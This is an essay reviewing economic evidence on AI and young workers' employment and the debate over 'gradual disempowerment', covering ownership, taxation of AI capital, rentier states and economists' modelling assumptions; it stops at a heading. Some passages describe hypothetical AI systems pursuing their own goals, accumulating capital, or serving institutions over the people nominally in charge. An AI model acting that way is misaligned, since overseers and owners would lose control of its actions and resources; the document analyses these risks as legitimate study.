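The economists expect little trouble for young people. Their median forecast for unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds in 2030 is 9.5%, or 11% if AI progresses rapidly. But US payroll records suggest that young workers in some occupations may already be doing worse.

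In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up substantially. They compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

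Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations now had 89, which is 19% lower than the 110 in the less exposed occupations. This is the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.

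Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. A general slump in software, for example, would have affected older programmers too. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. If junior hiring stays low, firms will eventually have fewer experienced workers to promote, so human skills could erode even if nobody planned it.

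Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or work on them together with the model. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mainly work with the model. This difference is the best reason to think that AI has something to do with the gap, because most rival explanations don't predict it.

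The size of the effect is much less certain. AI-exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. But it may also remove the effects of disrupted schooling during the pandemic, which are unrelated to AI.

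The exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The reversal of the boom accounts for about 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17.

The gap between the most and least exposed groups is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points at the ADP firms but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources' results match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figure to the whole economy and describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

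### Interest rates, remote work and the Danish evidence

Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap, Fortune (2026) reported. US rates began to rise in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

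Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home makes junior employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones that language models can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. In a study that measures only AI exposure, the effects of remote work could easily look like effects of AI.

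To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They measured the share of new hires who were junior. Tested separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted that this share would fall about 5 points more by 2025 in occupations with high exposure than in those with low exposure. When they tested the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then compared employers and regions that had offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar ones that had not, and again found less junior hiring where remote work was offered.

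Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. In their main comparison, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which remote work can't easily explain. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by the position's seniority and the other by age, which may account for much of the disagreement.

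The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on his newsletter Forked Lightning, that junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He bases this on a chart by Lambert and Schindler, who themselves date the sharp break to late 2022. Employ America, a US policy research group, notes that only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. It is hard to see how so few firms could have caused a nationwide decline by then, but the 2023 figure is weak evidence about why the gap was still widening in 2026.

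The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not behind the weak job market for young people, because unemployment has risen among those with and without degrees, even though graduates are considerably more exposed to AI. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for youth unemployment as a whole, but a weaker one against the payroll study, which also shows declining employment among young workers in exposed occupations that employ few graduates.

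Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone there uses it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to administrative records of work and pay. Lambert and Schindler report that the study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Karger and colleagues, it also found a fall in early-career employment like the American one, but the fall was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI.

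That is probably the best evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. But it covers only the period to late 2024, and a firm might also hire less because it expects to use AI later. In the closest American check, which is cruder, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most. This supports the simple explanation but is only suggestive, because states differ in many other ways.

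AI has probably reduced the hiring of young workers in some US occupations, but by an amount that nobody has yet measured convincingly.

### What would count for or against the premise

None of this research was written in response to Kulveit and colleagues. It bears on whether AI has begun to displace workers, while their premise concerns AI that can do nearly all work. Such AI could still make human labour worthless even if remote work explained the entire 19% gap. If AI explained the gap instead, young people might still find other jobs, as workers displaced by earlier technologies generally did.

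Early data can also exaggerate losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which draws on US employment records going back to the 1970s, argues that job losses show up before job creation. The main ADP sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it would miss people who found work at a start-up.

Pay data are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change salaries, and the figures leave out bonuses and shares. Opposite effects could also cancel out. Earlier work by Autor and Thompson suggests that pay can rise when a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, because the remaining work requires more expertise, and fall when it takes over the hard parts.

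Even healthy wages across the whole economy would be weak evidence against the premise, because wages could still collapse later, and labour's share of income could shrink towards zero while wages stayed healthy. The labour share is therefore the better indicator.

Small changes in the labour share will not settle whether the premise is true. The economists forecast a share of 55% in 2030 if AI progress is slow and 52% if it is rapid, and a rise in profits unrelated to AI could easily produce a difference of that size. A fall to 50% by 2050 would match their overall forecast. The premise would have much stronger support if the share fell well below 45% and kept falling while output grew quickly, especially if experienced workers also lost their jobs and could not find others that paid as well. Falling pay for the tasks that only people could still do would be a further warning, since it would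 suggest that human labour was no longer scarce.

The best evidence against the premise would be a labour share that stayed near its present level for many years while AI took over a large part of the work. The economists expect generative AI to assist with about 10% of US work hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050. If it reached 40% and workers still received 55% of national income, people who predict a collapse would need to explain why it had not happened. They could reply that assisting with a task differs from doing it alone, and that the collapse comes only when few tasks are left. Answering them would also require evidence that new kinds of human work had appeared and kept their high pay for years after firms had every reason to automate them.

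## Whether losing wages means losing influence

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people who lose their wages would also lose influence, so it matters whether they could keep their property and political power without wages. Income, ownership and influence don't always go together. Someone who lives on a state allowance has an income but may own nothing. A small shareholder owns part of a company but has almost no say in how its managers run it, while a voter with no income or shares can still help to dismiss a government.

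Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people could still live well on capital, redistribution or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). To refute them, a critic therefore has to show that ownership or votes would keep people in charge of an economy that no longer depends on their work.

### Living from capital

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, forum notes responding to the paper, that if people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, who spend them on things people want. Much of the economy might then consist of making chips and running data centres, but only because these help produce what human customers will pay for.

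Davidson doubts that AI systems would pile up money of their own. Even if they earned wages, their owners could quickly build more hardware and run more copies, and competition among the copies would push their wages down to the cost of running them. If they did earn more than that, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. Kulveit, replying beneath the notes, summed up this position as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". (An index fund holds a small piece of every company on a list, usually the largest ones.)

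Most people own very little of the stock market. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and ordinary houses are of no use in automated production.

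Trammell and his co-author, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, write about inequality after full automation and do not mention the gradual disempowerment paper. They argue that inequality caused by saving has corrected itself until now. When the rich accumulate more capital, the return on it falls and wages rise, because extra capital adds little without more workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Once machines can do the work, capital is useful without workers. Fortunes can then grow without limit, and people who save more or earn higher returns keep pulling further ahead.

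The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same rate of return, the American figure would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for American wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the rich own the assets that gain most from automation.

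Small savers also have trouble buying into the companies that grow fastest. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. A commenter answering Davidson on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another replied that the same rules would shut out most AI systems too, so they give AI no advantage over people. This seems right. The ownership figures are a reason to expect power to pass to a small group of people, as Davidson does, but they are little evidence of whether it would pass to machines. The quarter of Americans with no wealth may not be much better off in the first case than in the second.

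### Landowners and kings

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge argues that people who start out with plenty of capital might still lose their position. He compares humanity with the aristocracies that owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began. They had capital and political control, and the new industries needed enormous investment, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players.

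In Millidge's account, the aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital, since factories and railways earned far more than farmland. Spreading their investments would not have solved this, because most of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet. Landowners also set rents by how much wheat a field would yield. Only the industrialist knew what a factory there would earn, so he kept the difference. Those who did buy shares knew much less about the business than its managers and could do little more than prevent the worst abuses.

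Newcomers then diluted the old owners' share. Suppose that the economy doubles in each round of growth, that newcomers capture half of the new wealth, and that existing owners divide the other half in proportion to what they hold (the numbers are invented). After ten rounds, the original owners are 58 times as rich but own less than 6% of the economy, so their disempowerment is purely relative. Millidge says that even a 1% leak to newcomers would eventually dilute the old owners. This is true, but they would still own 95% of the economy after ten rounds, so the size of the leak matters a great deal. He thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half of new wealth.

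But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people, some of them aristocrats who had gone into industry. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the newcomers would have to be AI systems that hold property, or companies that no human owner really controls. A commenter under the essay notes that the law does not recognise property rights for AI. Another compares AI that reliably served its owners to a large part of the industrialists and their workers devoting themselves to enriching the aristocracy, which would then have had little to fear.

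Kulveit does not think obedient AI would solve the problem, because he expects the AI systems inside a company or ministry to serve that institution instead of the people nominally in charge of it. Such a company could reinvest its profits indefinitely, leaving its human shareholders immensely rich on paper while the money went into the company's next projects. This is a more plausible way for humanity to lose its share than AI systems acquiring money of their own, though it requires shareholders and courts to tolerate the arrangement for a long time.

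Several readers also objected to Millidge's account of the history, saying that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average. Historians of Britain have recently found that the landed elite's wealth lasted better than they once thought, although its political power clearly declined from the 1880s. If they are right, the example supports a somewhat different point, that aristocrats lost their power even though they kept much of their money. This may suit Kulveit and colleagues' argument better.

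Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. His co-author David Duvenaud also used the monarchy as an example in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. A commenter on Davidson's notes answered that English kings did not lose their power by inattention. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament again. The example shows that a title can outlive the control that once went with it, but the way the kings lost that control looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

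### Taxing an economy without workers

If ownership is too concentrated to protect most people, governments could tax the owners or spread ownership more widely. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how tax systems might adapt to AGI. They do not cite Kulveit and colleagues. Korinek, like Restrepo, advises Anthropic; the paper's Brookings page discloses that he is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The table combines Korinek and Lockwood's proposals with those of Trammell and Patel.

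| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state buys shares in AI companies for the public | The government controls the fund |
| Universal Basic Capital | Every citizen owns shares in AI companies | People may sell their shares and spend the money |
| Windfall clause | AI companies promise to share exceptional profits | The promise is voluntary |
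| Consumption tax | People pay when they buy goods and services | It misses output that no person consumes |
| Land and resource tax | Owners pay for holding what nobody can make more of | Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income |
| Progressive tax on capital or inheritance | The largest fortunes pay the highest rates | Owners can invest abroad |
| Tax on AGI capital | The state takes part of the AI systems' assets each year | Somebody has to be able to enforce it |

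If wages are 10% of national income, even a 100% tax on them raises no more than 10% of that income, so governments need new taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. Under a 25% consumption tax, someone with 125 to spend buys goods worth 100 and pays 25 in tax. A 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth would take the same 25. A consumption tax therefore reaches people who live off their wealth as well as people who work. A constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

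The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI itself. A tax on a family's AI tutor or cleaning robot is a consumption tax. A tax on a factory's computers would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave it for a later stage, when autonomous AGI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would then raise little revenue, and the government would have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

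In their simplest version of this problem, the best annual tax on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. If AGI systems hold 1,000 units of capital and it grows by 10% a year, people take 40 of the 100 new units. If it grows by 100%, people still take 40, but out of 1,000 new units. The faster the capital grows, the smaller the share of the new capital that goes to people, even under a tax designed entirely for their benefit. They accept a small share because the amount they can take the next year will be much larger.

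This suggests that a falling human share of income isn't always a sign of disempowerment. If people could raise the tax whenever they liked, they would still control the economy even while consuming only 4% of its output. Korinek and Lockwood assume people would have this power, since the planner in their model sets taxes according to human preferences. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a planner would exist.

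Trammell and Patel would tax capital directly and progressively, although they admit that this would slow growth more than such a tax does today. They would tax large inheritances in particular. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to, so taxing it discourages saving less than taxing people's capital while they are alive.

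Trammell and Patel's main worry is that capital would leave. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she might put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade, and at 100% this would take a year or less. Factories that don't need workers can also be located anywhere, so no country can easily tax capital unless others do too. They think a global agreement is necessary but have only a "tenuous hope" of one, based on the possibility that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

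Weinzierl (2025), commenting on an earlier version of the Brookings paper, is more encouraging. He notes that large economic changes have led to new forms of public finance before, though sometimes late, including the welfare state in the late 19th century, modern income tax in the early 20th and value added tax after that. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments needed their workers and soldiers throughout that period, so the record doesn't show what governments do when they need neither.

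### Depending on the state

Most of these measures rely on the government to collect money from the owners of AI and pass it on. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such redistribution may solve the economic problem but shifts the burden, because citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The state would also gain new leverage over citizens, since it could threaten to stop paying them.

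Consumption taxes would not make a government depend on people who live on public payments. If the government pays a citizen 125 and takes back 25 when she spends it, it could get the same result by paying her 100 and taxing nothing. She nominally pays tax but has no revenue to withhold. A shareholder who lives on dividends, by contrast, pays tax with money that did not come from the government, and he can threaten to move his capital abroad. Taxes would therefore continue to give people leverage only if they owned property.

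Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on courts and police. The commenter who answered for Kulveit made the good point that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single expropriation could ruin them permanently.

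Giving people shares protects them better than giving them money, because a government can cut a payment in its next budget but would have to confiscate shares. This is partly why Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself. Yet people can sell their shares, and those who did would have no wages to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how fast people may spend their capital, which would protect their income but restrict how they could use what they own. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property brings political power only if its owner is free to invest it as capital. On that view, a locked account that paid out a monthly sum would keep its owner comfortable without giving her much influence.

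In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud worries about how losing wages would change politics. He says that one person's earnings don't hurt anyone else when everyone creates their own wealth, but if everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less, and the government has to judge whose way of life to fund. He grants that people could also campaign together for a larger pot. He also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

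Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. On whether democracy would last, they observe that people can have power because their labor is needed, but also because they can do damage. AI might spread the ability to do damage even as it removed the need for workers. They compare keeping power widely shared to getting exercise, which people used to get from physical work and now have to get at the gym. Societies could find a new way to keep power widely shared, but they would have to do it deliberately.

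The ability to cause trouble is an odd foundation for democracy, and Duvenaud had already replied to this argument in an interview four months before the essay came out. He expects that if 30 or 40% of people had no work, plenty of time to protest and AI to help them, governments would be unable to tolerate the protests they tolerate now. Governments would also no longer need people to move about freely to get to work. The ability to cause trouble could then become the reason for a crackdown. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the police and the army still consist mainly of people, who can refuse to carry out a crackdown.

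### States that live on oil

The argument that losing wages means losing influence assumes that states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. This does not always hold. Pensioners and disabled people often pay little or no tax on wages, yet democracies spend a great deal on them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who may have parents to support. Their treatment shows that votes and family ties can protect a dependent minority, though it is weaker evidence about a country in which nearly everyone is dependent.

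Kulveit and colleagues rely here on the theory of the rentier state, a country whose government depends on income from oil or similar sources. According to the theory, people who pay no tax take less interest in what the government does, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning in reverse to South Korea and Taiwan, former autocracies where, it says, investment in education helped bring about democracy after two generations.

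Many autocracies with oil were autocratic before anyone found it there, so a list of them wouldn't prove the theory. A fair test would follow countries before and after they began to earn oil money and compare them with similar countries that had none. Political scientists dispute how much of the pattern holds up in such comparisons, and *Gradual Disempowerment* uses rentier states as an illustration without weighing that dispute. Norway, the best-known exception, was a democracy when it discovered oil in the North Sea and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can withstand large oil revenues. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI profits replaced wages.

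Norway still needs its workers, however. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay tax on their wages, so the country's experience doesn't show what happens when a democracy can do without them. Even an oil autocracy needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of these as well. For both reasons, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger. The comparison is also poor because oil stays under the ground of the country that taxes it, while the owners of AI capital can invest elsewhere. A government that lived on AI profits might have much less freedom than an oil monarchy, because it would have to keep the companies happy.

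How people lose rights also differs from how they gain them. Trammell and Patel discuss an argument by Garfinkel (2021) based on the theory that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. He reasons that workers would lose their political power once AI took away their economic power. The theory may well be right about the 19th century, but citizens who already have votes, courts and parties are in a better position to defend their rights than their ancestors were to win them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that life must get bad for people who aren't needed.

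### Power that workers lost while employers needed them

Labour economists who study bargaining power have a different objection. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that policy, not technology, has weakened American workers since 1979. They blame the decline of unions in the face of hostile employers, a federal minimum wage that Congress left unchanged for long periods, and economic policies that tolerated high unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute published their report ten months before the gradual disempowerment paper came out.

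Economists' disagreement about how much technology affects wages depends largely on how they think employers set them. If employers have to pay the market wage, a large change in relative pay must come from a change in supply or demand, and new technology is an obvious possible cause. Bivens and Zipperer instead argue that employers have the power to set wages, so unions, laws and the unemployment rate can change pay a good deal independently of technology. They point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth rose sharply, yet wages grew for most workers because unemployment was unusually low.

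Bivens and Zipperer also describe hiring software that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months, which employers used in the mid-2010s when each vacancy attracted too many applicants. Banning the software would have given jobs to some unemployed people instead of others, whereas more spending in the economy would have created more jobs. Similarly, they expect rules about AI to do less for workers than stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. They accept that AI could be the exception but saw no evidence of this when they wrote.

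This history is a problem for implicit alignment. American employers needed workers as much after 1979 as before, yet on this account workers lost much of their bargaining power. Being needed evidently isn't enough to make institutions serve people. It gives workers something to withhold, but they also need unions and laws to withhold it effectively. Governments have likewise neglected or oppressed many people whose labour they depended on.

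The remedy has a limit, though, because a union can't achieve much by striking if employers can manage without its members. Low unemployment also helps workers only because employers compete to hire them. Bivens and Zipperer are therefore more persuasive about the years in which AI does part of the work than about an economy in which it does nearly all of it. Korinek and Lockwood similarly conclude that policies that steer inventors towards technology that assists workers can support wages for a while, but stop working once labour has lost most of its value. Workers have the best chance of getting shares in AI companies, or legal rights that would be hard to repeal, while employers still need their labour.

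## The dispute over economists' assumptions about advanced AI

Almost every proposal for protecting people without wages relies on courts that enforce property rights and a government that answers to its citizens. Economic models usually take both for granted. Kulveit objects to this in his essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (4 February 2026), arguing that most economic modelling of a world with AGI is "irrelevant or actively misleading" and leaves people who rely on it more confused than if they had admitted they didn't know.

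Kulveit says the mathematics is usually right. A model reduces a very complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is deciding what to keep. Economists make that decision using intuitions they formed by studying human economies. With different intuitions, they could have found equally correct equations that led to the opposite conclusion. Kulveit notes that this criticism isn't new, and cites the economists Dani Rodrik and Paul Romer.

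### What Kulveit thinks economists leave out

One of the two assumptions Kulveit discusses at length is that only people consume. In standard models, a firm's profit matters because it eventually reaches a person who spends it. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would count as consumption too, and the economy could grow enormously without people getting much of what it produced.

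The other assumption is that people's preferences are fairly stable and self-interested. Kulveit compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living among adults. Parents can change what a child wants, often just by pointing out consequences, and the child knows too little to bargain well. The law therefore protects children from some kinds of influence. If adults needed similar protection from AI, models built on free choices in free markets would be a poor place to start. One commenter replied that liberal societies already have some paternalistic rules, for example about addiction, and could add more while staying liberal elsewhere. That seems right, but somebody would still have to write and enforce the rules.

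He deals with four more assumptions briefly:

- **Property rights are secure.** Ownership often amounts to a row in a database, which the state enforces if it is willing and able to.
- **Capital and labour are different things.** People can buy and copy AI systems like machines, but the systems may also make decisions and learn like workers.
- **Firms have a natural size.** Companies exist partly because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than buying from outsiders, and AI could make both much cheaper.
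- **Competitors can be counted.** An AI system can be copied or merged, so it is unclear how many players a market has.

Kulveit discusses stable institutions under property rather than in a separate entry, because anyone who assumes that property is safe is also assuming something about who governs. He ends by asking economists what system of government would be compatible with the economy they describe. This is his most important question for the gradual disempowerment argument, because the argument predicts that governments will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

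### Acemoglu and Trammell as examples

In a footnote, Kulveit gives two examples of the kind of work he means, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with them. When a reader asked for clearer examples, he replied that he hadn't wanted to dissect individual works. He linked to critiques of both that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and endorsed six of the points about Trammell and Patel's essay. He also estimated that the essay's central assumptions had about a 1 in 100 chance of holding, and Acemoglu's about 1 in 1,000, without showing how he reached either number.

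Acemoglu is an odd example of an economist misdescribing the economy after AGI, because he was forecasting a single decade in which AI takes over a small share of tasks. He estimated that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth over that decade. He may be badly wrong about how fast AI is improving, but that is a different mistake.

The charge is fairer against Trammell and Patel, but still only partly fair. They say at the start that they want to explore what follows from one model of inequality, without combining it with every other thought one might have about AGI. They are also open about their assumption about government. Their hopes for redistribution depend on democracy lasting, and they warn against expecting it to survive by default. But they never discuss AI systems that own property, and they treat future entrepreneurs as capital that people own and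 leave to their heirs. They also write that without a global tax on capital, approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when the transition occurs, or to their heirs, which many readers will take as a forecast.

Kulveit criticizes this move from a narrow result to a broad claim. He thinks economists can soundly either study a small part of the problem and mark clearly where the model stops applying, or follow every consideration that might reverse the answer, even into military technology or political philosophy. He objects to doing the first and letting people believe it was the second. Suppose ten considerations could each reverse a result, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. An analysis that takes the usual view every time then holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds.

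That figure depends on the ten being independent, which they probably aren't. If courts, elections and property rights all depend on the same political order, they will tend to survive or fail together. If the ten considerations fell into just two independent groups, the analysis would hold in 36% of worlds. Kulveit is right that the risk of error grows with each unstated assumption, but his example makes it grow about as fast as possible, unless one failure makes another less likely.

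A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, praises the economics but puts "close to zero trust" in the conclusions as a description of the future. The commenter argues that people control the state partly because they do its thinking and staff its army and police, and that the state's dependence on them for this work would shrink at about the same time as labour's share of income. The commenter also rejects Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people might keep power through their ability to do damage, arguing that engineered viruses kill people and are therefore a poor threat against a state that runs mostly on machines.

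### Replies from readers and economists

The reader who asked for examples had a good reason. Some models predict explosive growth or a shrinking labour share, and it isn't obvious that AI consumers or changeable preferences would undermine either prediction. If anything, AI systems that spent money on their own projects would reduce the human share further. Several of economists' models of AGI therefore hold up against Kulveit's objections, at least in their main results.

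Another reader thought the six points Kulveit had endorsed came down to two: AI might be misaligned in a way that harms people, and law, democracy or markets might break down. In this reader's view, Trammell should add a sentence saying he assumes neither will happen, but he needn't list ten assumptions.

Kulveit answered that the word "aligned" obscures whom or what the AI is aligned to. He imagines a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests the income. No AI system has disobeyed anyone, but the income reaches nobody, and even the philanthropist cannot redirect it if he changes his mind. Enough arrangements like this could leave people owning almost nothing.

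This is Kulveit's best example, and Trammell and Patel come close to it. They expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American law requires foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, but they would still grow quickly if returns were far higher. A foundation that earned 50% a year and spent 5% would be about 40 times as large after ten years. Trammell and Patel treat this as a matter of inequality between people, while Kulveit asks whether people still control the money at all. A government could raise the spending requirement, so this example too depends on whether it would want to.

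An economist who commented under the essay agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing. He wrote that getting a paper on transformative AI into a journal is a nightmare because referees dislike unfamiliar models and editors play it safe, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. This is one person's account. Much of the economic work on AGI has appeared as working papers, conference chapters and newsletter essays, which is consistent with what he wrote but isn't strong evidence for it, because economists circulate most of their work that way long before a journal accepts it.

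Others have argued that economists' training misleads them about AGI, because it gives them separate intuitions for labour and capital, and AGI fits neither. One sceptical reply is that economists simply expect AI to be less capable. The survey by Karger and colleagues counts against this reply, because forecasters disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

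### Korinek's lecture

Kulveit named Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids these mistakes. In December 2025 Korinek lectured at a workshop organised partly by people who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and the organisers call his talk the best introduction to the subject.

Korinek began with the history of scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce. An additional worker produced roughly what he ate, and the lords who controlled the land held the power. Machines then made land less important, and labour became the scarce input because people could not multiply as fast as machines. Korinek thinks this scarcity made people in rich countries about 20 times as well off as before. If new server farms can add workers, labour will no longer be the scarce input, and energy or certain minerals might take its place.

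He also told his audience that no economic law requires new technology to create jobs, and that an economy doesn't need human customers, since machines could produce for other machines indefinitely. He doesn't think anyone should want this. These two points directly address assumptions on Kulveit's list.

Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, so AI that excelled only at computer work would not by itself cause a dramatic takeoff in growth. However, firms would have a strong reason to invest in automating physical work too.

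One reader asked Kulveit what Korinek does differently. Judging by the lecture, Korinek is unusually clear about which economic regularities might end. But he said he had little to offer on the risks of AI itself, and his tax model with Lockwood assumes a planner who serves human preferences. His formal work thus holds government fixed, much as Trammell's does. If Kulveit still regards that work as good practice, his standard is mainly that economists should state their assumptions.

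### Putting AGI into an ordinary growth model

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, takes almost the opposite approach to Kulveit. In his 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, he keeps the standard models and argues that they already predict something unprecedented. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot.

Cunningham imagines 100 million AGI systems in the United States, each equivalent to one worker, with the number doubling every year. The country's effective workforce would soon roughly double each year too. In a standard production function that gives labour two thirds of income, he says, output would rise by a third a year even before firms built more machines. The formula actually gives an increase of about 59%, because doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Once capital catches up,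 output also roughly doubles each year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

The usual objection is that new technology takes decades to spread. Cunningham replies with a calculation in which actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. But he assumes that potential output doubles annually, so it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Under these assumptions, actual output is up by only 3% after the first year but has nearly tripled by the fifth.

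This result assumes that the 3.5% stays constant even as the gap grows larger than any past technology has produced. If builders, planning offices and customers can absorb only a certain amount of change a year, a larger gap won't speed them up. Potential output also requires chips and factories, which have to be built out of actual output. Cunningham shows that slow adoption doesn't automatically prevent explosive growth, but not that adoption would speed up as he describes.

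Cunningham also criticises the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who expected only modest extra growth from rapid AI progress. He thinks the survey's rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI. But that scenario still leaves some tasks to people, and those tasks could limit growth.

Cunningham makes a better point about the survey's uncertainty ranges. Some economists had explained their modest forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise or lower output. If they believed this, their pessimistic forecasts should have been lower for rapid AI progress than for slower progress. He finds they were generally higher. So even in their pessimistic forecasts, these economists don't seem to have given much weight to AI damaging the institutions an economy needs.

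Cunningham also says little about politics in the draft. He writes only that political structures largely follow from economic ones, so a radical change in the economy would probably affect them. His model shows how much an economy could produce, but it doesn't determine who would control the output.

### How economists have answered

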